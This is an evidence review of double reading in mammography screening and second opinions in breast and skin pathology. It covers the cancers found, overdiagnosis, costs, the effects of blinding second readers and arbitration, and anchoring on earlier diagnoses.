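Cancers that only one reader notices are, on average, less threatening. In the table below, each English and Dutch cell shows the figure for cancers that the first reader found, followed by the figure for those that only the second reader found. The Norwegian cells compare cancers that both readers flagged with those that only one flagged. The English grades, which describe how abnormal the tumour cells look, come from Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*

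| | England | Netherlands | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In situ (still confined to the milk ducts) | 22% / 31% | 18% / 26% | 16% / 25% |
| Invasive cancers of grade 1, the least aggressive | 25% / 32% | 40% / 59% | 29% / 38% |
| Invasive cancers of grade 3, the most aggressive | 21% / 15% | 12% / 15% | 24% / 13% |
| Invasive cancers that had reached the lymph nodes | not given | 23% / 18% | 24% / 16% |

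The English invasive cancers that only the second reader found were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm for the others. In the Dutch data, only the difference in grade 1 cancers was clearly larger than chance would explain, which is not surprising with only 82 extra cancers.

This supports the worry about overdiagnosis but can't settle the question. Small tumours are harder to see, so the cancers one reader misses and another finds will mostly be small, whether or not they would have grown. And in all three countries, most of the extra cancers were invasive. Of the 82 in the Netherlands, 61 were invasive, and 11 of those had already reached the lymph nodes.

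Nobody has measured overdiagnosis separately for the second reader's cancers, and estimates for screening as a whole vary widely. Health Imaging's *Breast cancer is overdiagnosed in 15% of screenings* describes a model of US data that put it at 15.4 percent of screen-detected cancers, while AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought* gives a range of 0 to 54 percent for earlier research. If the rate among the second reader's cancers were 30 percent, about double the model's estimate, the Dutch second readers would still have found about 57 cancers that were not overdiagnosed, or one for every 1,700 women.

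Norwegian data offer some evidence about what happens when a programme leaves such findings alone. Martiniussen and colleagues counted 117 interval cancers in women whom at least one reader had flagged but the consensus meeting had dismissed. Only four of the cancers were in situ. Among the invasive ones, half of those with a known grade were grade 3, and 42 percent of those with a known lymph node status had spread to the nodes, so these were not harmless tumours. But interval cancers are fast-growing almost by definition, so they can't show what share of all disputed findings is dangerous, and some may not have been in the spot that worried the reader.

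A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence, because a cancer that would have caused symptoms within two or three years is not overdiagnosed. The European Commission's reviewers pooled three studies and estimated 22 percent fewer interval cancers with double reading. But one of the three, by Duijm and colleagues, could only estimate the single-reader figure, because every woman in it had two readers. The reviewers found no studies of double reading's effect on deaths from breast cancer. The case for the second reader depends on finding more cancers, and on the assumption that a fair number of them are better found early.

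### What one more cancer costs

Posso and colleagues calculated that double reading cost €183,523 more than single reading for their 28,636 women. That is €16,684 for each extra cancer found, compared with an average of €8,287 per cancer with one reader. They concluded that double reading did not appear to be cost-effective, but called their results inconclusive and asked for studies that measure length and quality of life.

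Comparing the cost of an extra cancer with the average cost is a little unfair to the second reader, because the first reader has already found the easy cancers and any others will look expensive by comparison. Whether €16,684 is too much depends on what early detection is worth to the woman, which a cost per cancer doesn't measure.

Coolen and colleagues replied that radiologists account for less than 10 percent of the €66 that a Dutch screening examination cost in 2014. If the second reader receives half of that share, a second reading costs at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 per extra cancer, excluding the cost of tests on recalled women. The equivalent staff cost in Barcelona was €4.62 per woman and about €12,000 per extra cancer. Because the two programmes paid roughly similar amounts for a second reading, most of the gap in cost per extra cancer arises because the Dutch readers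 found twice as many extra cancers per thousand women. The Spanish figure is based on 11 cases.

Using two readers only for a woman's first screen is cheaper than using two for every screen, but in the Barcelona data it found just one more cancer than single reading, at a cost of €53,312. Using two readers for every screen found another ten, all in women who had been screened before. In Norway, too, one reader had judged the mammogram normal for 25 percent of the cancers found at later screens, compared with 20 percent at first screens. First mammograms are harder to read, but far more women are returning for later ones, so a programme that drops the second reader for them may lose most of the benefit.

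Small sums per woman add up over a national programme. Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* estimates that replacing the second radiologist with software could save several million euros a year in the Netherlands. Staff time may be a more serious constraint than money. According to *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)*, workforce problems have lengthened the Dutch screening interval from two years towards 32 months. If radiologists are in short supply, each second reading delays another woman's first reading, and none of these cost estimates includes the cancers that grow during the delay.

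## Does hiding the first verdict improve mammography screening?

Blinding the second reader probably helps, but how it helps depends on how the programme handles disagreements between readers. In a Dutch region that recalled every woman the readers disagreed about, readers found more cancers but also raised more false alarms after blinding was introduced. In England, where arbitrators settled disagreements, centres with blinded second readers found about as many cancers as other centres, with slightly fewer false alarms.

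### Alternating months in the Netherlands

Klompenhouwer and colleagues studied a region where second readers worked blinded one month and unblinded the next, from July 2009 to July 2011. The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers.

Sensitivity was 83 percent with blinded second readers and 76 percent with unblinded ones. Per 1,000 women, blinded reading found 0.9 more cancers at screening and left 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but led to 4.4 more recalls. That is about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found, so the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis about as often as ordinary recalls in this region, where 22 or 23 percent of recalled women had cancer under either method.

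More women without cancer also had biopsies. Cooper and colleagues cite a companion study in which benign biopsies guided by ultrasound rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens with blinding, and X-ray-guided ones from 4.7 to 5.9.

The two methods alternated by month in the same region over the same two years, which makes the comparison fairly strong. Differences in equipment or in the women screened are unlikely to explain the result. But individual women were not assigned at random, and the readers knew which kind of month it was. The study also included only about 770 cancers. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity is 2 to 13 percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller than the estimate.

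The result also affects how to interpret older research on double reading. The European Commission's reviewers pooled studies with blinded and unblinded second readers. They noted that one study lacked true blinding, and thought this would probably make the results of double reading look closer to those of single reading.

### Arbitrated disagreements in England

Cooper and colleagues had far more data, from 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. They compared women whose second reader did not know the first reader's verdict with women whose second reader did. Each centre had chosen whether to blind its second readers.

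| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded | England, blinded | England, unblinded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 44,491 | 42,996 | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Healthy women recalled, as a share of all women | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
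| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |

The sensitivities are comparable only within a country, because the Dutch researchers counted interval cancers for two years and the English researchers for three.

In England, blinding made almost no difference to sensitivity. The data included nearly 12,000 cancers, and the rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 points lower with blinding to 1.3 points higher. A gain as large as the Dutch one is very unlikely, unless differences between centres hid a benefit. Blinded second readers added 0.76 cancers per 1,000 women to the first readers' totals, and unblinded second readers added 0.79. The tumours were similar in size, grade and spread to the lymph nodes with and without blinding.

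When second readers were blinded, there were 2.2 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. That is a small difference for one centre, but the UK carries out more than two million screening examinations a year, according to de Vries and colleagues. If two-thirds of these still had unblinded second readers, as in the English data, and if blinding caused the difference, blinding those readers would spare nearly 3,000 healthy women a recall each year.

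### Copied recalls and copied passes

A second reader who knows the first verdict may make an alliterative error, which means copying the first reader's mistake. The copied mistake can be either a recall or a pass, and its consequences depend on how the programme handles disagreements.

| What the second reader copies | If the programme recalls every disputed woman | If arbitrators decide disputed cases |
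| --- | --- | --- |
| A recall | No change, because she would come back anyway | She skips arbitration, which might have cleared her |
| A pass | She goes home, although the second reader might have recalled her | She goes home, and the arbitrators never see her images |

Second readers in England seem to have copied some of the first reader's recalls. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers who could see that decision (unblinded) agreed 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for those who could not (blinded). Cooper and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and centres. For a woman aged 59 having her first screen, it estimated agreement at 74.7 percent for unblinded readers and 69.8 percent for blinded ones. Most women have their first screen at around 50, so the raw percentages better reflect everyday practice.

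English second readers showed no sign of copying passes. In the same model, after the first reader had passed a woman, the second recalled her 2.33 percent of the time when blinded and 2.32 percent when not. The raw figures for all screens were also nearly identical, at 1.70 and 1.69 percent. This may be because second readers learn very little from a pass. First readers pass about 95 percent of women, so a second reader expects a pass before opening the images. A recall is unusual, so it gives the second reader a reason to look again.

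When a second reader copies a recall they would not have made alone, the woman is much more likely to be healthy than to have cancer. In the data from Quinn and colleagues, who included only blinded readers, the second reader agreed with 93 percent of the first reader's recalls of women who had cancer, but only 55 percent of the recalls of women who did not. The second readers passed 7,896 women whom the first readers had recalled, and 262 of them had cancer. If an unblinded reader had copied some of those recalls at random, about 97 percent would have been false alarms.

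Arbitrators would have cleared many of these women. The next table shows the English decisions from the first reader to the final result. It assumes the programme recalled every woman both readers wanted to recall, which is not quite true because some centres arbitrated those cases too.

| Per 1,000 women in England | Blinded | Unblinded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reader recalls | 50.9 | 53.5 |
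| Both readers recall | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| Readers disagree | 35.7 | 33.7 |
| Arbitrators recall | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Final recalls | 39.6 | 41.6 |

With blinded second readers, 4.6 fewer women per 1,000 were recalled by both readers than with unblinded ones. Arbitrators recalled 2.7 more per 1,000, so about two fewer were recalled overall. Arbitrators had to review two more cases per 1,000 women, which seems reasonable if it spares two women a hospital visit.

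Skipping arbitration can also help a woman who has cancer, because no arbitrator can wrongly decide against recalling her. The English figures show no sign that this happened often enough to affect sensitivity.

### Why the Dutch region found more cancers

Second readers copying the first reader's recalls cannot explain the Dutch result. When a programme recalls every woman on whom the two readers disagree, the first reader's recall is enough to bring her back, whatever the second reader decides. In such a programme, blinding can increase cancer detection only if second readers recall more of the women whom the first reader passed, or if first readers behave differently.

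In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues returned to 84,927 of the Dutch mammograms, 43,184 with blinded second readers and 41,743 with unblinded ones. There were 1,452 recalls with blinding, of which 830 came from only one reader, compared with 346 of 1,188 recalls without blinding.

| Per 1,000 women in the Netherlands | Blinded | Unblinded |
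| --- | --- | --- |
| Both readers recall | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| Only one reader recalls | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Final recalls | 33.6 | 28.5 |

Blinding more than doubled the disagreements, adding about 11 per 1,000 women. If the first readers recalled women equally often in both kinds of month, the five extra recalls per 1,000 must have been women whom the first reader passed and the blinded second reader recalled, and the other six extra disagreements must have been women whom the first reader recalled and the second passed. Those six would have been recalled under either method.

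If that assumption is right, unblinded Dutch second readers copied the first reader's decisions to pass women as well as decisions to recall them. In England, by contrast, second readers recalled 16 women per 1,000 whom the first reader had passed, whether or not they were blinded.

The rules may have encouraged the Dutch readers to defer. A second reader who disagreed with a colleague's decision that a mammogram was normal sent the woman to hospital on their own judgement, whereas an English reader in the same position only referred the case to an arbitrator. Dutch readers were also less willing to recall women in general, so a colleague's decision not to recall may have influenced them more. Neither study tested these explanations, and the first readers may have changed their behaviour too.

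### Adding an arbitrator to the Dutch readings

To estimate the effect of arbitration, the Dutch team also had a third radiologist look back at the disputed mammograms and decide which women to recall. In one version, the radiologist decided every dispute; in another, only those over low-suspicion findings, which Dutch readers score as BI-RADS 0. These findings accounted for about a third of recalls, and only about 7 percent of the women recalled for them had cancer.

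The table combines results from Klompenhouwer and colleagues with the full-arbitration results that Cooper and colleagues summarise.

| Second reader | Disputed cases | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blinded | All recalled | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Unblinded | All recalled | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% | 23.2% |
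| Blinded | Third reader decides all | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Unblinded | Third reader decides all | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% | 27.5% |
| Blinded | Third reader decides low-suspicion cases | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% | 26.3% |
| Unblinded | Third reader decides low-suspicion cases | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% | about 26% |

With full arbitration, the Dutch results look much more like the English ones. Blinding slightly lowers the recall rate instead of raising it, and a larger share of the recalled women have cancer. Since the readings are the same and only the rule for handling disagreements has changed, this is good evidence that the rule explains much of the apparent conflict between the two countries.

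But arbitration also removed most of the gain from blinding. The third reader dismissed nearly 30 cancers that one of the blinded readers had found, compared with about a dozen in the unblinded group. Blinding creates more disagreements, so more women with cancer depend on the arbitrator's decision. A programme that blinds its second readers but has poor arbitrators could still miss the extra cancers that those readers find.

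Arbitrating only the low-suspicion disputes looks better. With blinded readers, it lowers the recall rate to 2.8 percent, the same as for unblinded readers without arbitration, but sensitivity is 81.2 percent compared with 76.0 percent for the unblinded readers. This is perhaps the best argument for blinding in the Dutch data, because more cancers are detected without more recalls. But the data include so few cancers that a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about 1 percentage point worse to 11 points better. Klompenhouwer and colleagues recommended this kind of arbitration for both blinded and unblinded reading.

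These are projections. The third radiologist knew that the decisions would not affect any patient, and people may judge old images differently from new ones. A radiologist deciding whether to send a patient home might be more cautious.

The region later moved to blinded reading, in 2015 according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*, a study of women whose breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes.

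### Did blinding cause the English difference?

English second readers recalled fewer women when they were blinded to the first verdict, 4.73 percent compared with 5.18 percent. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, 5.09 percent compared with 5.35 percent. This gap is smaller, but blinding the second reader should not affect first readers much, because they have no earlier verdict to copy.

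First readers' recalls were also more accurate when the second reader was blinded. Based on Cooper and colleagues' counts, 15.8 percent of the women recalled by first readers had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent when the second reader was unblinded. This 1.3-point gap is nearly as large as the gap in final positive predictive value, which was 22.1 percent with blinding and 20.6 percent without. Much of the apparent benefit was therefore present before any second reader had looked at the images.

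The centres that blinded their second readers may have had better readers, or served women whose mammograms were easier to judge. Blinding could also have improved the first readers indirectly. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people who regularly read without seeing a colleague's opinion may become better readers. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Six centres used both methods. Among their 179,573 women, the odds of recall were again lower with blinding (odds ratio 0.883, 95 percent credible interval 0.834 to 0.933). Differences between centres are therefore less likely to explain the whole difference in recall.

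Even within one centre, though, readers could choose whether the second reading was blinded. The first reader set the blinding option, and the second could change it during the session. If second readers tended to reveal the first opinion when they were unsure, the unblinded group would contain more difficult mammograms and so have more recalls, even if nobody copied the first opinion.

The evidence that second readers copy first readers' recalls is stronger than the evidence about the final results. First readers' recalls were more accurate at the centres that blinded second readers, so blinded second readers should have agreed with them slightly more often, but they agreed less often. The difference in first readers' accuracy would therefore make copying look less common than it is.

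Cooper and colleagues estimate an odds ratio for the effect of blinding on recall of 0.869 (0.826 to 0.913) for a woman of average age who has attended before, and 0.923 (0.864 to 0.986) for a 60-year-old woman at her first screen. Their abstract gives the second figure as the overall effect, but the first is more useful because nearly four in five of the women had attended before. At a recall rate of 3 percent, it would mean about four fewer recalls per 1,000 women. That is more than the raw difference of two per 1,000 because the model adjusts for age, earlier attendance and differences between readers and centres.

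The odds ratio for cancers found was 1.029 (0.970 to 1.089). The model gave an 83 percent probability that blinding was associated with more cancers found, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

A randomised trial of blinding would answer the question better, but there still seems to be none in breast screening. The English data come from a trial in which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues randomised the order in which second readers saw the mammograms, which made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. The centres decided for themselves whether to blind second readers. In 2021, Cooper and colleagues could find only one earlier study that directly compared blinded and unblinded second reading in a screening programme, the Dutch one. Researchers in pathology, however, have run experiments on the effect of an earlier diagnosis.

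### When the second reader can choose to look

The influence of a first verdict also depends on who gave it. De Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from the Scottish service, where the first opinion is hidden from second readers unless they choose to see it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Across 81 pairings of 11 readers, kappa averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

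Agreement was higher when the more experienced member of a pair read first than when that person read second. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's advantage in experience was −0.395. The order should make little difference if nobody looked at the first verdict. Shared training or similar skill can't easily explain the effect, because both are the same whichever colleague reads first.

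Experience explains only about 16 percent of the variation, if one squares the correlation. Kappa is also hard to interpret here because, as Quinn and colleagues found, it is heavily distorted when the condition is rare. Some of the spread between pairs may therefore reflect how often they recalled women. The Scottish records do not show when a second reader looked at the first opinion, so the researchers had to infer its influence from the pattern of agreement.

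The researchers found no link between a pair's agreement and the number of cancers it detected. This is only weak reassurance, because the pairs detected 712 cancers in total, an average of about nine each. A pair could miss one or two more cancers than it should, and the difference would be indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also left out interval cancers, which would show most clearly whether deferring to a senior colleague does harm, but which would have been too few to analyse by pair.

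Second readers can still correct the first verdict when they see it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists the first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. About half of the first readings came from software. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of those, or 38 percent.

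But nearly four in ten of the women in the experiment had cancer, so the radiologists had good reason to keep searching. In real screening, they would find fewer than one cancer per 100 women. The experiment also had no blinded group, so it cannot show how many more of the missed cancers the radiologists would have found without the marks.

### Hiding a technologist's warning

A later Dutch study tested blinding radiologists to a different kind of earlier verdict, that of the technologists who take the mammograms. The technologists also check the images for anything suspicious, and the software normally alerts the radiologists to their findings with a sound and a mark on the screen. In *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*, Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues hid these alerts in alternate months between September 2017 and May 2019, in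 a study of 109,596 women.

By then the two radiologists could not see each other's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements, so the study is a rough check on the earlier projection for blinded reading with arbitration. In the months when radiologists saw the warnings as usual, the programme recalled 2.4 percent of women, and 26 percent of the women recalled had cancer. The projection was somewhat optimistic, at 2.2 percent and 31 percent.

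Hiding the warnings lowered the recall rate to 2.1 percent and raised the positive predictive value to 31 percent. The number of cancers found hardly changed, at 6.5 per 1,000 women with the warnings hidden and 6.4 with them shown.

As with the English second readers, an earlier suspicion influenced the radiologists, but an earlier pass apparently did not. They recalled 45 percent of the women with a warning when they could see it, and 33 percent when they could not. Among women without a warning, they recalled 13.5 per 1,000 when the system showed warnings and 12.5 per 1,000 when it did not, so seeing that a technologist had raised no concern did not make them more willing to pass a woman.

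Two radiologists who see the same warning may make the same mistake. If the warning leads both to recall a healthy woman, they agree, so the third radiologist never sees the case. Hiding each radiologist's verdict from the other does not prevent this, because both still see the warning.

The technologists' opinions were still valuable. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist reviewed the women whom technologists had flagged and radiologists had passed. In the months with hidden warnings, these reviews led to 51 late recalls and found 19 cancers. In the other months, they led to two recalls and found one cancer. Without the reviews, a programme that hid the warnings would have missed those 19 cancers at screening. Its detection rate would have been 6.2 per 1,000, compared with 6.4 with visible warnings, a difference that chance could easily explain.

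Lorenz (2021), in *Prereading of Screening Mammograms by Technologists May Not Improve Interpretation*, reports that radiologists in the Dutch programme now read the images first and see any warning immediately afterwards, when they can still change their decision. This gives them a chance to catch a missed cancer without waiting up to six weeks for a review. Geertse told Lorenz that research would have to show whether the new order gives better results.

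## Does knowing the first diagnosis mislead a second pathologist?

Knowing the first diagnosis influences a second pathologist, sometimes towards a mistake. In a randomised trial, specialists in skin pathology tended to move towards the earlier diagnosis researchers showed them, even when their own had been correct. But in another study, groups of specialists who could see earlier diagnoses were about as accurate as groups who could not, probably because many of the diagnoses they saw were correct. The clearest drawback is that agreement between pathologists becomes a less reliable sign that the diagnosis is right.

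### What blinded second opinions achieve

A mammogram reader decides only whether to recall a woman, but a pathologist reading a breast biopsy must classify the tissue as benign, atypical (with abnormal cells that are not cancer), in situ cancer or invasive cancer. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) had 115 US pathologists each read 60 slides from a set of 240 breast biopsies without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. A reading counted as correct if it matched the category that three experienced breast pathologists had agreed on.

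The researchers then simulated second opinions by combining these readings in every possible group of three, which gave more than five million combinations. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third decided between them, unless all three gave different answers, in which case the middle diagnosis became final.

Single pathologists misclassified 24.7 percent of the slides. With a second opinion on every slide, the rate fell to 18.1 percent. It was lowest, at 14.3 percent, when all the opinions came from pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week. Working alone, these pathologists misclassified 21.5 percent, so about three points of the ten-point improvement came from choosing them and seven from the extra opinions.

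Pathologists seem to know fairly well which slides need a colleague's attention. When the simulation added second opinions only where the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required it, misclassification fell to 19.2 percent, and this drop was most of the possible improvement. But second opinions also corrected some errors on slides the first pathologist had considered straightforward.

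Atypia remained difficult. Single pathologists misclassified 52.2 percent of the atypical slides, and no strategy brought this below 34 percent.

The test set contained a much higher share of difficult slides than a laboratory would normally see. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) used readings from the same study to estimate that, across the US health system, a single pathologist would agree with the expert panel on 92.2 percent of biopsies. Second opinions for all biopsies would raise this to 95.1 percent, cutting wrong diagnoses by more than a third, from 7.8 to 4.9 percent.

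### Why a majority can repeat an error

Second opinions help much less with moles and melanomas. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019), Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 187 pathologists, who each read 48 slides from a set of 240. The diagnoses fell into five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. Second opinions on every slide lowered the misclassification rate only from 47.9 to 44.8 percent.

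Nearly all of that improvement came from correcting diagnoses that were too severe, which fell from 6.3 to 3.1 percent of readings. Diagnoses that were too mild barely changed, at 41.6 percent with one pathologist and 41.7 percent with second opinions.

The voting rule explains much of this. Let q be the chance that a pathologist calls a particular slide too mild. The final diagnosis is too mild if at least two of the three pathologists make that error. If they judge the slide independently, the probability is

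3q² − 2q³.

A vote makes an error rarer if fewer than half of pathologists make it, and more common if more than half do. If 20 percent of pathologists would give too mild a diagnosis, the final diagnosis is too mild 10 percent of the time, but if 60 percent would, that rises to 65 percent.

The skin results follow this pattern closely. Each table cell gives the error rate for one pathologist, then the rate with second opinions on every slide.

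| Expert panel's diagnosis | Too severe | Too mild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class I: harmless or mildly abnormal mole | 7.8% / 3.3% | not possible |
| Class II: moderately abnormal mole | 12.5% / 7.2% | 62.8% / 65.8% |
| Class III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 5.5% / 2.2% | 54.1% / 54.9% |
| Class IV: thin invasive melanoma | 9.1% / 4.7% | 48.1% / 47.7% |
| Class V: thicker invasive melanoma | not possible | 27.9% / 26.0% |

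The two error rates above 50 percent rose, and all the others fell. The small improvement for thicker melanomas also shows how much slides differ in difficulty. If every slide in that class had a 27.9 percent chance of being read as too mild, second opinions would have cut the rate to 19 percent. The actual rate was 26.0 percent, so there were probably a few melanomas that most pathologists underrated and many that hardly anyone underrated. Pathologists who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, as radiologists can with faint tumours on mammograms.

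Voting helped with breast atypia even though more than half of single readings were wrong, because the errors went in two directions. If one pathologist calls an atypical slide benign, another calls it in situ cancer, and a third calls it atypical, the third reading is the middle one, so the final diagnosis is correct.

Some of the "too mild" skin diagnoses may reflect a dispute about where melanoma begins. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined growths from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the growths originally called abnormal moles. An expert panel that uses modern specialists' standard will count many diagnoses made under the older one as errors, but a second opinion can't settle which standard is better for patients.

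The reviewers' expertise mattered more than their number. General pathologists working alone misclassified 52.8 percent of the skin slides. The rate was 50.1 percent when other general pathologists gave the second and third opinions, and 46.0 percent when a specialist in skin pathology broke the ties. When specialists gave both later opinions, it was 40.7 percent, about the same as for one specialist working alone (40.5 percent). With three specialists, it was 36.7 percent.

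### Second opinions only for serious diagnoses

About two-thirds of US pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, according to Elmore and colleagues, and most of these require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In their simulation, this was the only strategy that did not clearly reduce misclassification. The rate fell from 24.7 to 23.9 percent, which could be due to chance. Single pathologists had misread only 3.9 percent of invasive cancers, so a second pathologist had few errors to correct. The policy may still be worthwhile for the few patients it spares from the wrong treatment.

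Extending second opinions to every initial diagnosis of atypia, in situ cancer or invasive cancer had a larger effect, cutting the share of benign slides that pathologists rated too severely from 12.9 to 6.0 percent. But like double reading only for recalls, this policy cannot catch a cancer that the first pathologist mistakes for benign tissue.

In skin pathology, getting a second opinion only when the first pathologist diagnoses invasive melanoma can add errors. When Piepkorn and colleagues tested this policy, diagnoses that were too severe fell from 6.3 to 3.8 percent of readings, but those that were too mild rose from 41.6 to 44.7 percent. The rise was largest for thin melanomas, where the share with too mild a final diagnosis went from 48.1 to 57.4 percent. Two colleagues could outvote a first pathologist who had correctly recognised a thin melanoma, while those the first pathologist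 missed were never reviewed.

*Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* covers 121 growths from real patients that pathologists elsewhere had diagnosed and two specialists at a regional melanoma unit then reviewed. The specialists disagreed with the first diagnosis in 68 cases. In about 30, the final diagnosis was radically different, and the original errors were split almost evenly between too severe and too mild. Five growths that the first pathologists had called benign turned out to be melanomas, and a laboratory that sought second opinions only on growths diagnosed as melanomas would have missed them.

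Still, a selective policy may suit a health system whose main concern is unnecessary treatment. In *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology*, overtreatment fell from 4.7 to 1.8 percent of biopsies when only atypia, in situ cancer and invasive cancer received second opinions. This policy also had the lowest projected cost of care in the year after biopsy, at $5.907 billion compared with $6.049 billion without second opinions. Second opinions for everyone resulted in less undertreatment, at 2.6 percent, but slightly more overtreatment, at about 2.3 percent, presumably because second reviews of benign tissue sometimes raise false alarms.

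In a similar model for US skin biopsies, however, second opinions did not reduce undertreatment. Second opinions for everyone lowered the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 8.0 to 3.6 percent, but the share that were too mild rose from 8.8 to 9.1 percent. They also cost over $10 million more per 100,000 biopsies.

### A trial with deliberately conflicting diagnoses

All the second opinions in these simulations were blinded, but in practice most skin specialists see the first diagnosis before making their own. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* describes a randomised trial of how seeing the first diagnosis affects the second.

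The trial had 149 specialists in skin pathology and slides from 90 patients. In the first phase, each specialist read 18 slides with no earlier diagnosis. At least a year later, they read the same 18 slides again, and UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* notes that they weren't told they had seen the slides before. This time, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for a random selection of the slides and said that no earlier diagnosis was available for the rest. The two phases produced 5,322 readings.

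The earlier diagnoses were real, but the researchers randomly chose whether each would be more or less severe than the participant's own diagnosis from the first phase. They would have learned little from a matching diagnosis, because a participant who repeated it could have been copying a colleague or just being consistent.

Pathologists also change their minds without any prompting, so the trial needed the slides with no earlier diagnosis for comparison. Participants were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis when they saw one as when they saw no earlier diagnosis. They were 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder diagnosis when they saw a milder one. If 20 in 100 participants would have moved to a more severe diagnosis anyway, seeing one would raise that to about 30.

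MDedge reports how much knowing an earlier diagnosis raised the chance that participants would shift their own diagnosis toward it, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The results are given separately for participants whose own first diagnosis had been correct and those whose own had been wrong.

| Participant's first diagnosis | Shown a more severe diagnosis | Shown a milder diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
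| Correct | 1.96 (1.31–2.93) | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) |
| Wrong | 1.46 (1.27–1.68) | 1.32 (1.07–1.64) |
| All participants | 1.52 (1.34–1.73) | 1.38 (1.19–1.59) |

The figure of 1.96 is the most worrying, because it means that seeing a wrong, more severe diagnosis nearly doubled the chance that a specialist would change a correct diagnosis to a more severe one. It doesn't prove that specialists who were right were easier to sway than those who were wrong. The intervals overlap, and specialists who were right probably had less reason to choose a more severe diagnosis on their own, so the same absolute increase would look larger in relative terms.

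Elmore told MDedge that the stronger pull towards severe diagnoses fits pathologists' concern about missing something. That is plausible, but the overall intervals for the two directions also overlap.

Before the trial, 31 percent of participants said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them. Seeing a more severe earlier diagnosis still made these participants 1.29 times as likely to raise their own. Participants who had admitted to some influence were 1.64 times as likely to do so, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Milder earlier diagnoses influenced both groups almost equally. No participant had described the influence as great, according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022).

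The researchers think they may have underestimated the effect. AJMC reports that they suggested some participants had kept notes from the first phase, which would have made them less likely to rely on the diagnosis they were shown. On the other hand, Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, said in University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the difficulty of the slides was a possible reason for the large effects. An earlier diagnosis would probably sway specialists less on an obvious case, but Kerr pointed out that second opinions matter most in hard cases.

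### Why unblinded specialists were not less accurate

Another study by Kerr and Elmore seems to contradict the trial. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared blinded and unblinded opinions on 100 skin slides, 20 from each of the five classes. First, 74 specialists gave blinded opinions. Another 151 then gave unblinded opinions, with the second specialist seeing the first diagnosis and the third seeing both earlier ones. For comparison, the researchers formed blinded groups of three from the 74 specialists' readings. The final diagnosis was again the majority opinion or, if there was none, the middle one.

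A single specialist was right 65.3 percent of the time. Groups of three were right 69.2 percent of the time when blinded and 69.9 percent when unblinded. Blinded and unblinded groups also performed similarly on the 45 hardest slides and when the researchers merged the five classes into three.

The difference lies in which earlier diagnoses the participants saw. In the trial, the earlier diagnosis always fell in a different class from the participant's own first diagnosis, so anyone who had been right the first time saw a wrong one. In the study by Kerr and colleagues, the later specialists saw the earlier specialists' actual diagnoses, which were often correct.

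In an invented set of 100 slides, two equally good pathologists working independently would each be right on 65. Both would be right on 50, only the first on 15, only the second on another 15, and neither on 20. If the second pathologist sees the first's diagnoses and adopts them for a third of the slides in each group of 15, this corrects five errors and creates five new ones. The second pathologist is still right on 65 slides but agrees with the first more often.

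If two pathologists are equally accurate, the number of slides that only the first gets right equals the number that only the second gets right, however much their errors overlap. The second pathologist's gains and losses from seeing the first diagnosis therefore cancel. Seeing it lowers the second pathologist's accuracy only if the first pathologist is less accurate, or if wrong diagnoses are more persuasive than correct ones.

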